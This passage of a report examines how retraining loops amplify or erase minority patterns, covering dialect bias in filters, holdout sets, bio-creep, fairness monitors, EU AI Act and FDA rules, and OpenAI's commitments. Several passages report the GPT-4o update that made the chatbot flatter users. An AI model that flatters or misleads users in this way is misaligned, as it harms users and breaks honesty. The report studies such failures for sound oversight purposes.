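Kim and colleagues' figures for the NSFW-T filter illustrate what a developer gives up. In a hypothetical collection of one million messages, 2% are in African American English and the rest are in standard English, and 5% of each group are harmful. If the filter worked on these messages as it did on image requests, it would catch 71.6% of the harmful messages in standard English and 88.1% of those in African American English. It would also wrongly remove 15.6% of the harmless messages in standard English and 32.4% of those in African American English.

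| Policy | Harmful messages left | Harmless dialect messages left | Dialect's share of harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 50,000 | 19,000 | 2.0% |
| Same filter for everyone | 14,025 | 12,850 | 1.6% |
| Filter only standard English | 14,906 | 19,000 | 2.4% |
| Filter everything, then have speakers restore harmless dialect messages | 14,025 | 19,000 | 2.4% |

The common filter removes 72% of the harmful text, but also about a third of the harmless dialect text. Exempting the dialect saves 6,150 harmless messages and lets in 881 harmful ones, or one for every seven saved. With the exemption, 5% of the dialect text would be harmful, compared with 1.7% of the standard English. A model trained on this mixture could learn to associate the dialect with abuse, which would probably hurt the dialect's speakers most.

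Human review avoids the dilemma, but dialect speakers would have to read 7,031 flagged messages, less than 1% of the collection, and the developer would first need to identify which messages are in dialect. Whether the result is acceptable also depends on the baseline. A share of 2.4% is too high if the standard is the original 2%, but much too low if the model should reflect a population in which 10% speak the dialect.

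A better filter would reduce the trade-off. When Kim and colleagues retrained NSFW-T's underlying model with equal numbers of examples from each dialect, the gap largely disappeared. Most of the gain came from training on more dialect text, the kind of text earlier filters have been deleting.

Developers can also label harmful text instead of deleting it. Stranisci and Hardmeier report that the makers of Llama 3 detected toxic text without removing it and used the results later. They also cite evidence that deleting toxic text makes a model worse at recognising toxicity. Keeping labelled text lets a model learn to recognise both abuse and dialect, though developers must then train it not to produce the abuse.

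### When the majority of raters decides

Developers train filters and reward models on people's ratings of what is acceptable, and often treat the majority's answer as correct. At least three crowdworkers rated each tweet behind Sap and colleagues' 46.3% figure, and the most common answer became the label. Preference training can have a similar bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier research in which reward models often scored texts in African American English lower.

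One argument for using majority ratings is democratic. A company needs some rule for what its model may say, people disagree about what that rule should be, and a vote counts each of them equally. If developers overrode the vote whenever they thought it was mistaken, a few unelected employees would set the norms for millions of users.

But crowdworkers are not an electorate. If 10% of raters speak a dialect, 59% of random five-person panels will include no speakers of it, and fewer than 1% will have a majority of speakers. Even a perfectly representative vote would let outsiders decide how members of a small group may talk to each other, and democracies commonly limit what a majority can impose on a minority.

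Raters may also lack information that would change their answers. Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers, about three-quarters of them white, whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone. The share of yes answers fell from 42.5% to 33.1% when the researchers told raters which dialect a tweet was probably in. Sabadin and colleagues cite a later study in which raters with more racist beliefs were more likely to call the dialect toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic.

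Suppose 10 speakers of a dialect and 90 outsiders rate a greeting, and 1 of the speakers and 72 of the outsiders find it offensive. The majority label is "offensive", by 73 votes to 27, but the training data record it as certain, so the next model never learns that nine of the ten dialect speakers disagreed. Well-informed people can also disagree without either side being mistaken. The two students who judged web sentences for Stranisci and colleagues wanted to delete some advertisements for sex work because the ads treated women as commodities, and to keep others because deleting them would make sex workers invisible.

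A developer could keep the two groups' ratings separate, showing that 80% of outsiders and 10% of speakers object to the greeting, but would still need a rule for acting on those numbers. If either group's objection is enough to remove a phrase, outsiders can still remove the greeting. If the speakers always decide, the greeting stays, but an insult they aim at someone else might stay too. It seems fairer to give most weight to the people a message addresses or attacks, although the developer often can't tell who they are from a sentence copied from a web page.

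Separate ratings can also hide disagreement within a group. Deas and colleagues' three readers were all native speakers with some training in linguistics, and they largely agreed on which texts a native speaker had written. But their agreement on whether a text was appropriate for a model to generate was only 0.19, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed no more often than chance on whether a text reinforced stereotypes. Averaging their answers would have hidden this, so a developer who wants to know what speakers think would also have to keep the individual ratings.

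## Tests that reveal amplification and erasure

Once a developer decides what share a pattern should have, they have to measure successive models to tell whether they are moving away from it. Data from the deployed system are a weak guide because earlier models helped produce them. More useful tests compare the latest model with something it could not have influenced.

### A reference set from before the loop

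A *reference set* is a fixed test set collected outside the retraining loop. A team gathers examples before the first model goes live, asks people to label them and keeps them out of all training data. It then tests each generation of the model on them and stores the individual answers as well as the score. For a language model, text from before 2022 is a convenient source because web pages then contained almost no generated text.

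Such a set catches slow decline that a comparison with the previous model's labels misses, as it did for the digit classifiers that looked nearly perfect when scored against their predecessors' labels. It can't reveal the loss of a pattern it never contained, and it preserves any bias of the people who labelled it.

A reference set also goes out of date. If a score falls, the model may have deteriorated, or newer data may have taught it current usage at the expense of older usage. The team can tell more by collecting a second set, again without the model's influence, and running both models on both sets. The results might look like this:

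| | Original reference set | New reference set |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 90% | 78% |
| Latest model | 84% | 89% |

The latest model scores 11 points higher on current language but 6 points lower on the older patterns. That loss is a problem if anyone still uses those patterns. A team that had thrown away the original test set would see the gain but miss the loss.

### How many cases a small group needs

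If a group makes up 2% of cases and the model's accuracy for it falls from 90% to 60%, overall accuracy falls by 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 percentage points. With a reference set of 1,000 cases, the standard error of overall accuracy (the typical size of its chance error) is about 1 point, so the team would probably not notice the drop.

Separate results for each group help only if the test set contains enough cases from each one. Here the group has 20 cases, so at 90% accuracy the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 20), or about 7 points. A fall of 30 points would probably stand out, but a fall of 10 could easily be chance. Reducing the standard error to 2 points takes 225 cases from the group, and a random sample would need 11,250 cases to include that many. Oversampling, which means deliberately collecting extra cases from the group, requires fewer cases in total. The team then weights the group at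 its true 2% share when it calculates overall accuracy.

Running both models on the same cases also reduces the noise. Suppose that, of the 225 cases, the new model fails 20 that the old one got right and gets 5 right that the old one got wrong. The net loss is 15 cases, or 6.7 points, with a standard error of about 2.2 points. If each model were tested on a different sample, the standard error would be about 3.2 points.

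A group's average can hide erasure too. If 15% of the group's members are over 65 and accuracy falls from 90% to 50% only for them, the group's average falls by 6 points and the overall average by 0.12. But there are soon too many intersections of groups to test them all. Five traits with two values each produce 32 combinations, and ten produce 1,024. Even if nothing had changed, testing 32 combinations at the usual 5% threshold would give one or two false alarms on average. A team therefore has to choose the important combinations in advance, preferably with people who know where the system has failed before, and collect enough cases of each.

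### Comparing with every earlier model

A team also has to decide how much worse an updated model is allowed to be. A natural rule is to accept any new model that is at most slightly worse than the current one. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) shows how a medical model can deteriorate over a series of updates that each satisfy this rule. Drug researchers call this problem *bio-creep*.

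In one of their simulations, each update lowered either sensitivity (the share of ill patients the model flags) or specificity by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25 points, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. The rule allowed a loss of up to 5 points on one measure if the other improved, so every update was acceptable compared with the previous version. But each pair of updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points, so a model that began at 90% on both would fall to 77.5% after 20 updates.

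Comparing each update only with the original model has a different weakness, because a company can lose every improvement made since then. When Feng and colleagues simulated proposals that first improved and then alternated between getting worse and getting better, this rule did about as badly as approving every update. They propose requiring each new model to be acceptable compared with every model approved so far, which kept bio-creep under control. However, in the simulation with alternating proposals, comparing only with the latest model gave the best average performance.

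To guard against erasure, a team would have to apply the rule to each group separately. With 225 cases and a standard error of 2 points, even a 5-point limit on losses is hard to enforce. Feng and colleagues also assume that new monitoring data represent the population, but a feedback loop can make this untrue. The comparison is safer on a reference set. The team then needs only the old models' stored answers, unless it later adds test cases and has to run the old models on them.

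### People kept free of the model's influence

An operator can learn what would happen to today's patients or customers without the model by keeping a random share of cases outside its influence. Old examples and old models cannot show this. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) work out this method for medical risk scores in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*.

Their main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers the risk but carries a slight risk itself, so doctors use the score to decide who should take it. As with the septic shock warnings, a model retrained on successfully treated women will underestimate the danger. With a holdout set, the clinic picks some women at random, calculates no score for them, and treats them as it would have before the score existed. The next model trains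 only on their records. The clinic can't train the next model on women who received a score but no aspirin, because their low scores are partly why doctors didn't give them aspirin.

A holdout set can reveal errors that ordinary accuracy checks miss. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe a person whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. Repeated retraining might settle on a score of 30%. Doctors would then give mild treatment, which lowers the actual risk to 30%, so the score looks correct. Records from similar people in a holdout set would show the untreated risk of 50%.

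A larger holdout set reduces the model's errors, but more patients lose benefit by being held out. Suppose that a clinic has 10,000 patients, that each held-out patient loses 1 unit of benefit, and that each of the other patients loses 100/n units through the errors of a model trained on n held-out patients. The total loss is 10,000 units if the clinic holds out 100 patients, 1,900 if it holds out 1,000, and 5,100 if it holds out 5,000.

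An ethical objection to holdout sets is that held-out patients get worse care so that others can benefit. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues answer that a holdout set limits the harm to a small group, whereas a biased score harms the whole population. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the total harm need only grow in proportion to the population to the power 2/3, so a population eight times as large has four times the harm, or half as much per person. With a method that leaves a lasting error in the score, the harm per person does not shrink as the population grows. The argument for holding patients out is strong when the true risks keep changing and the score improves care, and weaker if either condition fails.

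Withholding a model's score from some patients is harder to justify when a group is small. Suppose a region has 50,000 patients, 1,000 of them from one minority, and a reliable model needs 500 held-out patients from the minority and 500 from everyone else. Half of the minority patients would go without the score, compared with about 1% of the others. Pooling records from several regions would spread the burden more fairly. Who bears the risk also depends on the field. When a bank approves a few applicants at random, the bank takes on most of the risk, although a borrower who can't repay suffers as well.

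Holding people out doesn't remove every influence. Doctors may have picked up habits from the score, and other models in the same hospital may still affect the patient's treatment. A holdout set also can't include people who have stopped coming to the hospital.

### Estimating feedback strength from three models

If an operator can't hold anyone out, it can try to infer the model's influence from the way its predictions change. Hardt shows that three successive models are enough if his simple feedback formula holds. Let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be their predictions for the same item, and δ the penalty on large predictions. Then:

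β = (1 + δ)(f₃ − f₂) / (f₂ − f₁)

s = (1 + δ)f₂ − βf₁

Suppose there is no penalty and the predictions are 1.0, 1.6 and 1.96. The first change is 0.6 and the second is 0.36, so the feedback strength is β = 0.36/0.6 = 0.6. The stable signal is s = 1.6 − 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.0. From these three predictions, the operator can calculate early on that retraining will converge to s/(1 − β) = 1.0/0.4 = 2.5, two and a half times what the item would achieve without the model's influence.

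An operator can repeat the calculation for each group. For the music service described earlier, the results would be 0.2 for one group of musicians and 0.8 for the other, revealing a difference that a check of predictions against outcomes had missed.

The method fails if the outside world changes between rounds, because it attributes the whole change in predictions to feedback. Two quite different situations can produce the same three predictions:

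| | Constant world | Changing world |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback strength β | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Stable signal in the first round | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Stable signal in the second round | 1.0 | 1.64 |
| Successive predictions | 1.0, 1.6, 1.96 | 1.0, 1.6, 1.96 |
| Resting point | 2.5 | 2.05, if the signal stays at 1.64 |

In the changing world, most of the rise comes from people liking the item more, but the formula would still give a β of 0.6. Three predictions alone can't distinguish the two cases. Randomly splitting users into two halves can, because outside changes affect both halves equally. If the platform gives an item more prominence for one half, as though its prediction were 1 unit higher, and that half watches 0.6 units more than the other, then β is 0.6.

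The formula is also sensitive to noise. If chance moved the middle prediction from 1.6 to 1.5, the estimate of β would rise to 0.92 and the resting point to 7.25. If chance moved it to 1.7 instead, β would be estimated at 0.37 and the resting point at 2.1. Predictions for small groups tend to be the noisiest, so the estimate is least reliable for the groups where an operator most needs it.

### Tracking gaps after deployment

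Between updates, operators can monitor the live system's decisions. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* recommends repeating bias audits after deployment, because updates and shifts in the data can introduce new biases. Many tools were not built for ongoing monitoring. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), the open-source toolkits AIF360 and Fairlearn assess a model's fairness only at a single point in time. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify recalculates bias measures on a schedule and raises an alert when a measure's confidence interval for one period's data falls outside an allowed range.

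That rule can miss a small but persistent gap. Suppose the operator allows a gap of 5 points and measures 7 every week, give or take 3. The range of 4 to 10 always overlaps the allowed values, so the alert never sounds. The paper proposes a CUSUM monitor, which adds up the weekly excess. Here it would add 2 points a week and pass an alarm level of 10 in the sixth week.

Frequent checking makes false alarms more likely. An operator who makes 20 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors whose error bounds can hold for all time points at once. They update their fairness estimate after every decision, in less than a millisecond. But the estimate covers every decision so far, so it can hide unfairness in a new model. If 90,000 fair decisions come before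 10,000 with a 10-point gap, the gap over the whole history is about 1 point.

*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents an open tool that plots the gap between groups, using either the whole history or a recent window, and warns when the gap crosses a chosen limit. The paper applies it to the Google Play Store's content moderation decisions for December 2025, taken from a public EU database. Automated systems consistently made more than 90% of the decisions on Italian and English content. For German content, the share often dropped below 80% but approached 100% at weekends.

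Baumeister and colleagues suggest that some languages may have too few fluent moderators. Their comparison shows who gets human review, but not which decisions were wrong. Auditing is also harder for outsiders because the company may update the model after they measure it. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) study how many labelled examples an auditor needs in this situation, and which updates leave the difference in approval rates unchanged.

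*Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) provides the longest record of how such gaps change over time, covering 1.74 million surgical cases at American veterans' hospitals from 2013 to 2023. The researchers trained models on the first year of data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then measured their performance every quarter by race and sex. They kept one version of the models fixed and used software to adjust the other version's predicted risks whenever they drifted too far from actual outcomes across all patients.

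In the fixed models, the accuracy gap between women and men widened for all three outcomes. Updating brought it back to near its original size for readmission, slowed its growth for death and made no difference for pneumonia. The result also depended on the measure. In the fixed pneumonia model, the match between predicted and actual risk became more similar for women and men, but only because it got worse for men. Updating improved the match more for men than for women, which left a wider gap than in the fixed model.

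The models ran on past records and never influenced anyone's care, so these gaps changed without any feedback. An operator who sees a gap widen therefore can't assume that the retraining loop caused it. Even this large dataset was too small for some groups. It contains 11,396 cases involving Native American patients from 2014 on, or about 290 a quarter. At a death rate of 1%, that means about three deaths a quarter, far too few to measure how well a model predicts them. The researchers compared only Black and white patients.

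### Looking for rare content in generated output

A generative model has no single correct answer to check, so testers have to sample its output many times. Suppose an expression appears in 0.1% of a model's answers and retraining halves that share. A tester who collects 10,000 answers from each model would expect to see the expression 10 times before retraining and 5 times after, a difference that could easily be chance. With 100,000 answers from each, the expected counts are 100 and 50, a difference too large to plausibly be chance.

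A test that only counts the items in a category can miss changes in its content. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained image generators on mixtures of real and generated pictures of clothing and accessories, adding small random changes to some of the generated ones. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The random changes had made images of bags less typical and caused the classifier to label other items as bags. A count of dialect texts could likewise stay stable while imitations replaced authentic texts.

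Chance also makes a single chain of models hard to interpret, and a company sees only one. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simpler experiments, a rare pattern's typical examples fell below half their original share in about 26% of chains with identical settings. The researchers therefore forecast the risk from many separate single rounds of training, a method a developer could use before deployment. For nine of ten types of model, the forecasts were off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. For the tenth, they were off by 16.4 points because its output kept drifting, which the single rounds did not capture.

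Different measures of variety can move in opposite directions. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, retrained GPT-2, a small language model, on its own output for nine generations. In samples of 13,000 words, the number of different words fell by 24%. Yet the chance that two randomly chosen words were the same fell by almost half, so a diversity score based on that chance would rise. The model had lost rare words but also used its most common words less often. In longer samples, the number of different words fell by 43%, so the size of the drop means little without the sample size. Training on human text could also move the two measures in opposite directions while the model's predictions improved. Srivastava therefore recommends reporting several diversity measures at a stated sample size and a separate measure of quality.

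Quality measures can also hide the loss of rare patterns. *GRAFT* (2026) examines ELF, a language model that matched human text in its use of common words but underused rare ones. A standard test missed this because it scores text by the probability GPT-2 assigns to it. GPT-2 gives rare words a low probability, so a model that avoids them can score better. The problem also largely disappeared in translation, where ELF could copy rare words from the source. Testing whether a model still produces a pattern therefore requires prompts that don't contain it. A separate test can show whether the model can still interpret the pattern.

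In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), Wright, Masud and colleagues asked 27 chatbots about 155 topics using 200 prompt templates. They split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims and grouped claims with the same meaning. Comparing samples of equal size can understate the difference between a repetitive model and a more varied one, because the sample captures nearly everything the repetitive model would say but misses much of what the other would. The researchers therefore estimated each sample's coverage, mainly from the claims that appeared only once. If 100 of 1,000 claims appear only once, about 10% of further claims would be new. They cut the samples down to equal coverage before comparing them.

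The variety of claims in chatbots' answers generally rose over three years of releases, which is evidence against steady narrowing. But all the models offered less variety than a web search, and on topics specific to one country, their answers reflected English-language knowledge more than local knowledge. Variety can therefore rise overall while smaller communities remain poorly covered. The releases also differed in much more than their training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of retraining.

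To detect amplification, testers can give every generation of the chatbot the same prompts and have a judge score the answers for flattery or another trait, as Roe and colleagues did. Testers should compare each score with the first generation's as well as the previous one's, because small increases add up, just as small losses do in bio-creep. If the judge is a model and the company updates it, the new judge must also score the old answers. Otherwise, a change in the judge could look like a change in the chatbot.

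Records of where the training data came from help to explain such a change. A developer can record which model version wrote, labelled or selected each item. It is better to do this as it happens, because detectors often miss generated text, especially outside English. The developer should also calculate the generated share for each group. In a dataset of a million documents, 20% may be generated overall, but 80% of the 20,000 in a small dialect. Developers can't use these records to identify text from other companies' models unless those companies mark it.

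### Ratings, reports and expert testers

Thumbs-up counts are a poor way to find out who is harmed. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 votes, 200 of them from speakers of a dialect, and 80% of each group's votes are positive. An update then halves the dialect speakers' approval to 40%. If all 200 keep voting, overall approval falls only to 79.2%. If the 120 dissatisfied speakers leave instead, 7,920 of the remaining 9,880 votes are positive, and overall approval rises to 80.2%. Splitting the votes by group would reveal the fall in the first case, but in the second it would show 100% approval among the remaining dialect speakers. Users may also approve of an answer that harms them, as the flattering GPT-4o update showed.

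People who do recognise a harm may not use the thumbs at all. For *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), Frik, Bernd and colleagues inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that eight had no way to give feedback. They also tested a prototype with 13 users of eBay, a partner in the study. Each user imagined a problem, such as a biased or inaccurate answer, and tried to tell the company about it. Users readily chose the thumbs for unhelpful answers, but some who considered their problem serious looked instead for a way to report it or reach customer support.

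Existing products that offered a list of complaints always included answer quality, but only sometimes bias, harm or offensive content. Frik and colleagues recommend keeping the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and adding a separate "Report a problem" option. They also suggest merging bias and offensiveness into one category, because users who chose the first also chose the second. This would simplify the form, but the company could no longer count reports of bias separately, and a polite answer can still be biased. The 13 users were aged 36 to 70, fluent in English and reacting to imagined problems. Their behaviour shows how a report can go wrong, but not how many harmed users never send one.

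Expert testers can notice problems that nobody thought to measure, but a company may overrule them, as OpenAI did before its flattering update. A company can guard against this by deciding in advance which testers may stop a release and who must answer their objections in writing. Testers still see only a small sample. If a fault appears in one conversation in 1,000, a team of ten testers who each hold 50 conversations has a 39% chance of seeing it even once. The chance is much higher if some testers belong to the groups at risk, because a fault that is rare overall may appear in half of the conversations in their dialect.

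## Laws, standards and company procedures for model updates

A test protects users only if someone is required to run it and someone can act on a bad result. For most deployed models, the operator decides whether to run the test and whether to act on the result. EU law on high-risk AI and US law on medical devices limit that freedom, but the EU has postponed its main duties for high-risk AI until December 2027 or later.

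### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, specifically addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning after release. According to the text published by the European Commission, makers of these systems must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any feedback loops that arise. The article does not set a numerical limit or prescribe a test.

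Under the EU AI Act, an AI system can count as high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its maker intends it for a sensitive use, such as hiring, credit scoring, education or law enforcement. Video recommenders and general-purpose chatbots normally fall outside these categories. But a company that builds a CV-screening tool on top of a chatbot becomes the provider of a high-risk system, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE). The provider is the company legally responsible for the system, usually its developer.

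It is less clear which systems "keep learning". Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes them as automatically adapting how they carry out their functions. A credit model that engineers retrain by hand every quarter may not fit that description, although it goes through the same feedback loop. Article 10 covers most of this gap because it applies to every high-risk system that learns from data. Providers must examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". The data must also suit the groups of people on whom the system will be used.

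*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats feedback loops as one cause of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it now receives. Engineers often retrain the model in response. If the model itself caused the shift, retraining may make the problem worse, so a provider needs to find the cause before choosing a remedy.

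Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime after release, and to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, they must also analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one model estimates patients' risk before surgery and another, on the ward, uses that estimate to set its alarm thresholds. If an update makes the first model more accurate for elderly patients, the ward model receives scores on which nobody has tested it. Its alarms may get worse even though its vendor has changed nothing.

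The monitoring duty does not cover sensitive operational data held by police forces. This exception could include records of where officers patrolled and what they found, which a provider would need to detect runaway feedback in predictive policing.

### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The Official Journal of the European Union published the law on 24 July, and it came into force on 27 July. According to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Lawmakers cited delays in preparing technical standards and national authorities.

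Articles 10 and 15 therefore do not yet apply. The omnibus does not expressly postpone the monitoring duty, but that duty covers only high-risk systems, and the omnibus does postpone the rules that define them. Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, gives the same two dates for the duty to report serious incidents.

Systems on the market before these dates are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly. The omnibus does not specify whether retraining on new data counts as such a change. If retraining doesn't count, a company could release a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep retraining it for years without having to comply. Systems intended for public authorities, including the police, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

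Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output as artificial, which could help developers keep generated content out of their training data. Since 2 December 2026, this rule has also covered systems released before August 2026. The marks will help only if they survive when people copy and edit the content.

### Updates that need no new assessment

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment, which checks whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, before the system goes on the market. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Changes to a system that keeps learning are exempt if the provider set them out in advance, in the first assessment and the technical documentation.

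For most of the sensitive uses, the provider carries out this assessment without an outside body, so it sets the limits within which its own model may change. CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. A provider that promises only to keep overall accuracy above a certain level could stay within its plan while results for a small group become much worse, although it would still have to meet the Act's other requirements on bias.

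Comparing updates with the original assessment offers some protection against bio-creep. Under the EU product rules that the Act draws on, a change is substantial if it takes the product outside its original risk assessment. If that assessment set a limit on the loss, a provider can't justify a large total loss by showing that each update was only slightly worse than the last.

CERRE also considers a retailer whose HR department regularly retrains a hiring tool on the latest twelve months of applications, and the tool's performance shifts slightly between demographic groups. It is unclear whether this is routine maintenance or a substantial modification. If it is a substantial modification, the retailer becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties; otherwise, the vendor remains responsible for a model trained on applications it may never have seen.

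CERRE suggests treating a significant change in bias as one sign of a substantial modification. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in the outcome, gave support or input to CERRE's series of papers, though CERRE states that the views are the author's own.

### Change control plans for medical devices

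In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law lets the maker get that permission in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*, which the FDA reviews together with the application to sell the device. The FDA's current recommendations for these plans are in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

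A plan has three parts. The description of modifications specifies what will change and how the changed device should perform. The modification protocol explains how the maker will manage data and retrain, test and release the software, and it sets the acceptance criteria in advance. The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

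Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without a new application for each one. The guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). According to the FDA's December 2024 version, plans can cover both software that retrains itself and updates that engineers make by hand.

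Under that version, training and test data should also typically represent the device's intended patients, for instance in race, ethnicity, sex, age and severity of disease. The maker should keep test data separate from training data and generally collect the two at different sites. The device must remain safe and effective across the intended patient populations.

This is more specific than the EU rule. However, a representative test set contains few patients from a small group, so the maker would also need extra cases from that group and a separate pass mark for it. Data from other hospitals are also a poor measure of untreated risk if doctors there already act on the device's predictions.

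US law guards against one form of bio-creep. Many makers get a device onto the market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the new device must match the version that the FDA authorised before those changes, so a decline in one company's product can't lower the standard for its competitors. Within a single product, preventing decline depends on the acceptance criteria in the plan.

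### Binding rules and voluntary guidance

The FDA's guidance is not binding, and a maker may use another approach that satisfies the law. The law allows the FDA to require that a plan include performance requirements and notification if the device does not work as intended.

Technical standards are voluntary too, but a provider that follows a *harmonised* standard, one that the EU has officially recognised, is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. International standards do not have this effect unless the EU recognises them. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* recommends evaluating robustness with ISO/IEC TS 25058, on the quality of AI systems, and the ISO/IEC TR 24029 series, on neural networks. It also suggests anomaly detection for monitoring models in use. VDE, a German technical association, recommends ISO/IEC 5259 on data quality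 and ISO/IEC 8183 on the data life cycle. These two standards could help a provider organise its records of which data each model generation used and where the data came from.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework recommends that organisations plan how they will monitor a deployed system, collect users' input, respond to incidents and manage changes. Organisations have to follow it only if a contract or another rule requires them to.

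| Text | Legal force | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Binding | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU duty to mark generated content | Binding | Applies |
| US law on change control plans | Binding, but makers choose whether to submit a plan | Applies |
| FDA guidance on those plans | Voluntary | Current version dates from August 2025 |
| ISO standards and NIST framework | Voluntary | Available for use |

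### What OpenAI promised

Companies also write their own rules. Before April 2025, OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a release. After an update made GPT-4o flatter users, the company promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process.

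OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to list their known limitations. It also said that, in some cases, users would be able to volunteer for an "alpha" test before launch.

These changes address the main failure of April 2025, when OpenAI gave good metrics more weight than testers' doubts. They do less for small groups, because OpenAI did not promise to measure results by group, and people who volunteer for early testing are probably keener on the product than the average user. OpenAI also still decides whether a problem is serious enough to block a launch.

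Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI has kept these promises, because a company need not reveal that it blocked a release. The best evidence would be a documented case in which testers' objections stopped an update that users liked. OpenAI's 2026 account of its models' habit of mentioning goblins is evidence of greater openness, but the company published it after the habit had spread across several models. Because this habit is mostly harmless, the case doesn't show whether OpenAI would hold back a model with a harmful one.

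### One update under three sets of rules

Suppose 3% of the people who use or depend on an AI system belong to a small language group, and 80% of ratings are positive in both that group and the majority. An update raises the majority's figure to 83% and lowers the small group's to 60%. The overall figure rises to 82.3%, so the update looks like a success.

| | Hiring tool in the EU, from December 2027 | US medical device with an authorised plan | Chatbot under OpenAI's promises |
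|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to notice? | The provider, through bias checks and monitoring | The maker, if the plan tests the group separately | The company's staff, but no promise covers results by group |
| Who can stop the update? | The provider; authorities can order corrections later | The maker, which must not use the plan to release an update that fails its tests | The company |
| Who hears about it? | Authorities, if it is a serious incident | Whoever the plan requires the maker to notify, if the device does not work as intended | Users, if the company knows of the problem and lists it |

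In all three cases, the people best placed to notice the harm work for the company that made the update. The hiring tool's provider has the clearest duty to look for it. According to the Act's preamble, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination could therefore count as one, but somebody would first have to recognise the drop in ratings as discrimination.

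National equality bodies will be able to request a provider's documentation through the authorities that supervise the market. The documentation will help only if the provider recorded results by group. None of the four articles above requires the provider to tell rejected applicants that an update made the tool worse for people like them.

If the same update to the hiring tool were made in December 2026, the AI Act's high-risk rules would not require anyone to look for the harm. Applicants could still rely on other anti-discrimination laws, but they would first have to suspect that something was wrong.

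### Cost and delayed fixes

Companies object that assessing every update would cost too much. Cursor, for example, can release a new version of its coding assistant every five hours, or about 1,750 a year. The assistant is not normally a high-risk system, but fully assessing each version would be impossible at that pace. Plans approved in advance are a good answer because companies do most of the work only once. With 225 test cases for each of ten groups, a company would need 2,250 cases, which it could reuse across many versions and refresh from time to time.

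Testing still costs more per person for small groups. A company might stop offering its service in a small language instead of testing it, which would also remove that language from its future data. Public funding for shared test sets would reduce this risk, since several companies could use the same cases.

Another objection is that review delays repairs. A hospital model may become less accurate while its maker waits for permission to retrain it, which harms patients. When ChatGPT began flattering its users, OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night it recognised the problem. A rule requiring weeks of review for such a change would have prolonged the harm.

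A change control plan can reduce the delay by authorising specific repairs in advance, including a return to an earlier version. But returning to the previous version is not always safe. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored, for example, was also sycophantic. A company should therefore keep several earlier versions and know how each performed for each group.

### The need for sensitive data

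To measure results by group, a company has to know who belongs to which group. EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity, religion and health, and people may have good reason not to give it to an employer or the police. A duty to check for bias could lead companies to collect data that they or others later misuse.

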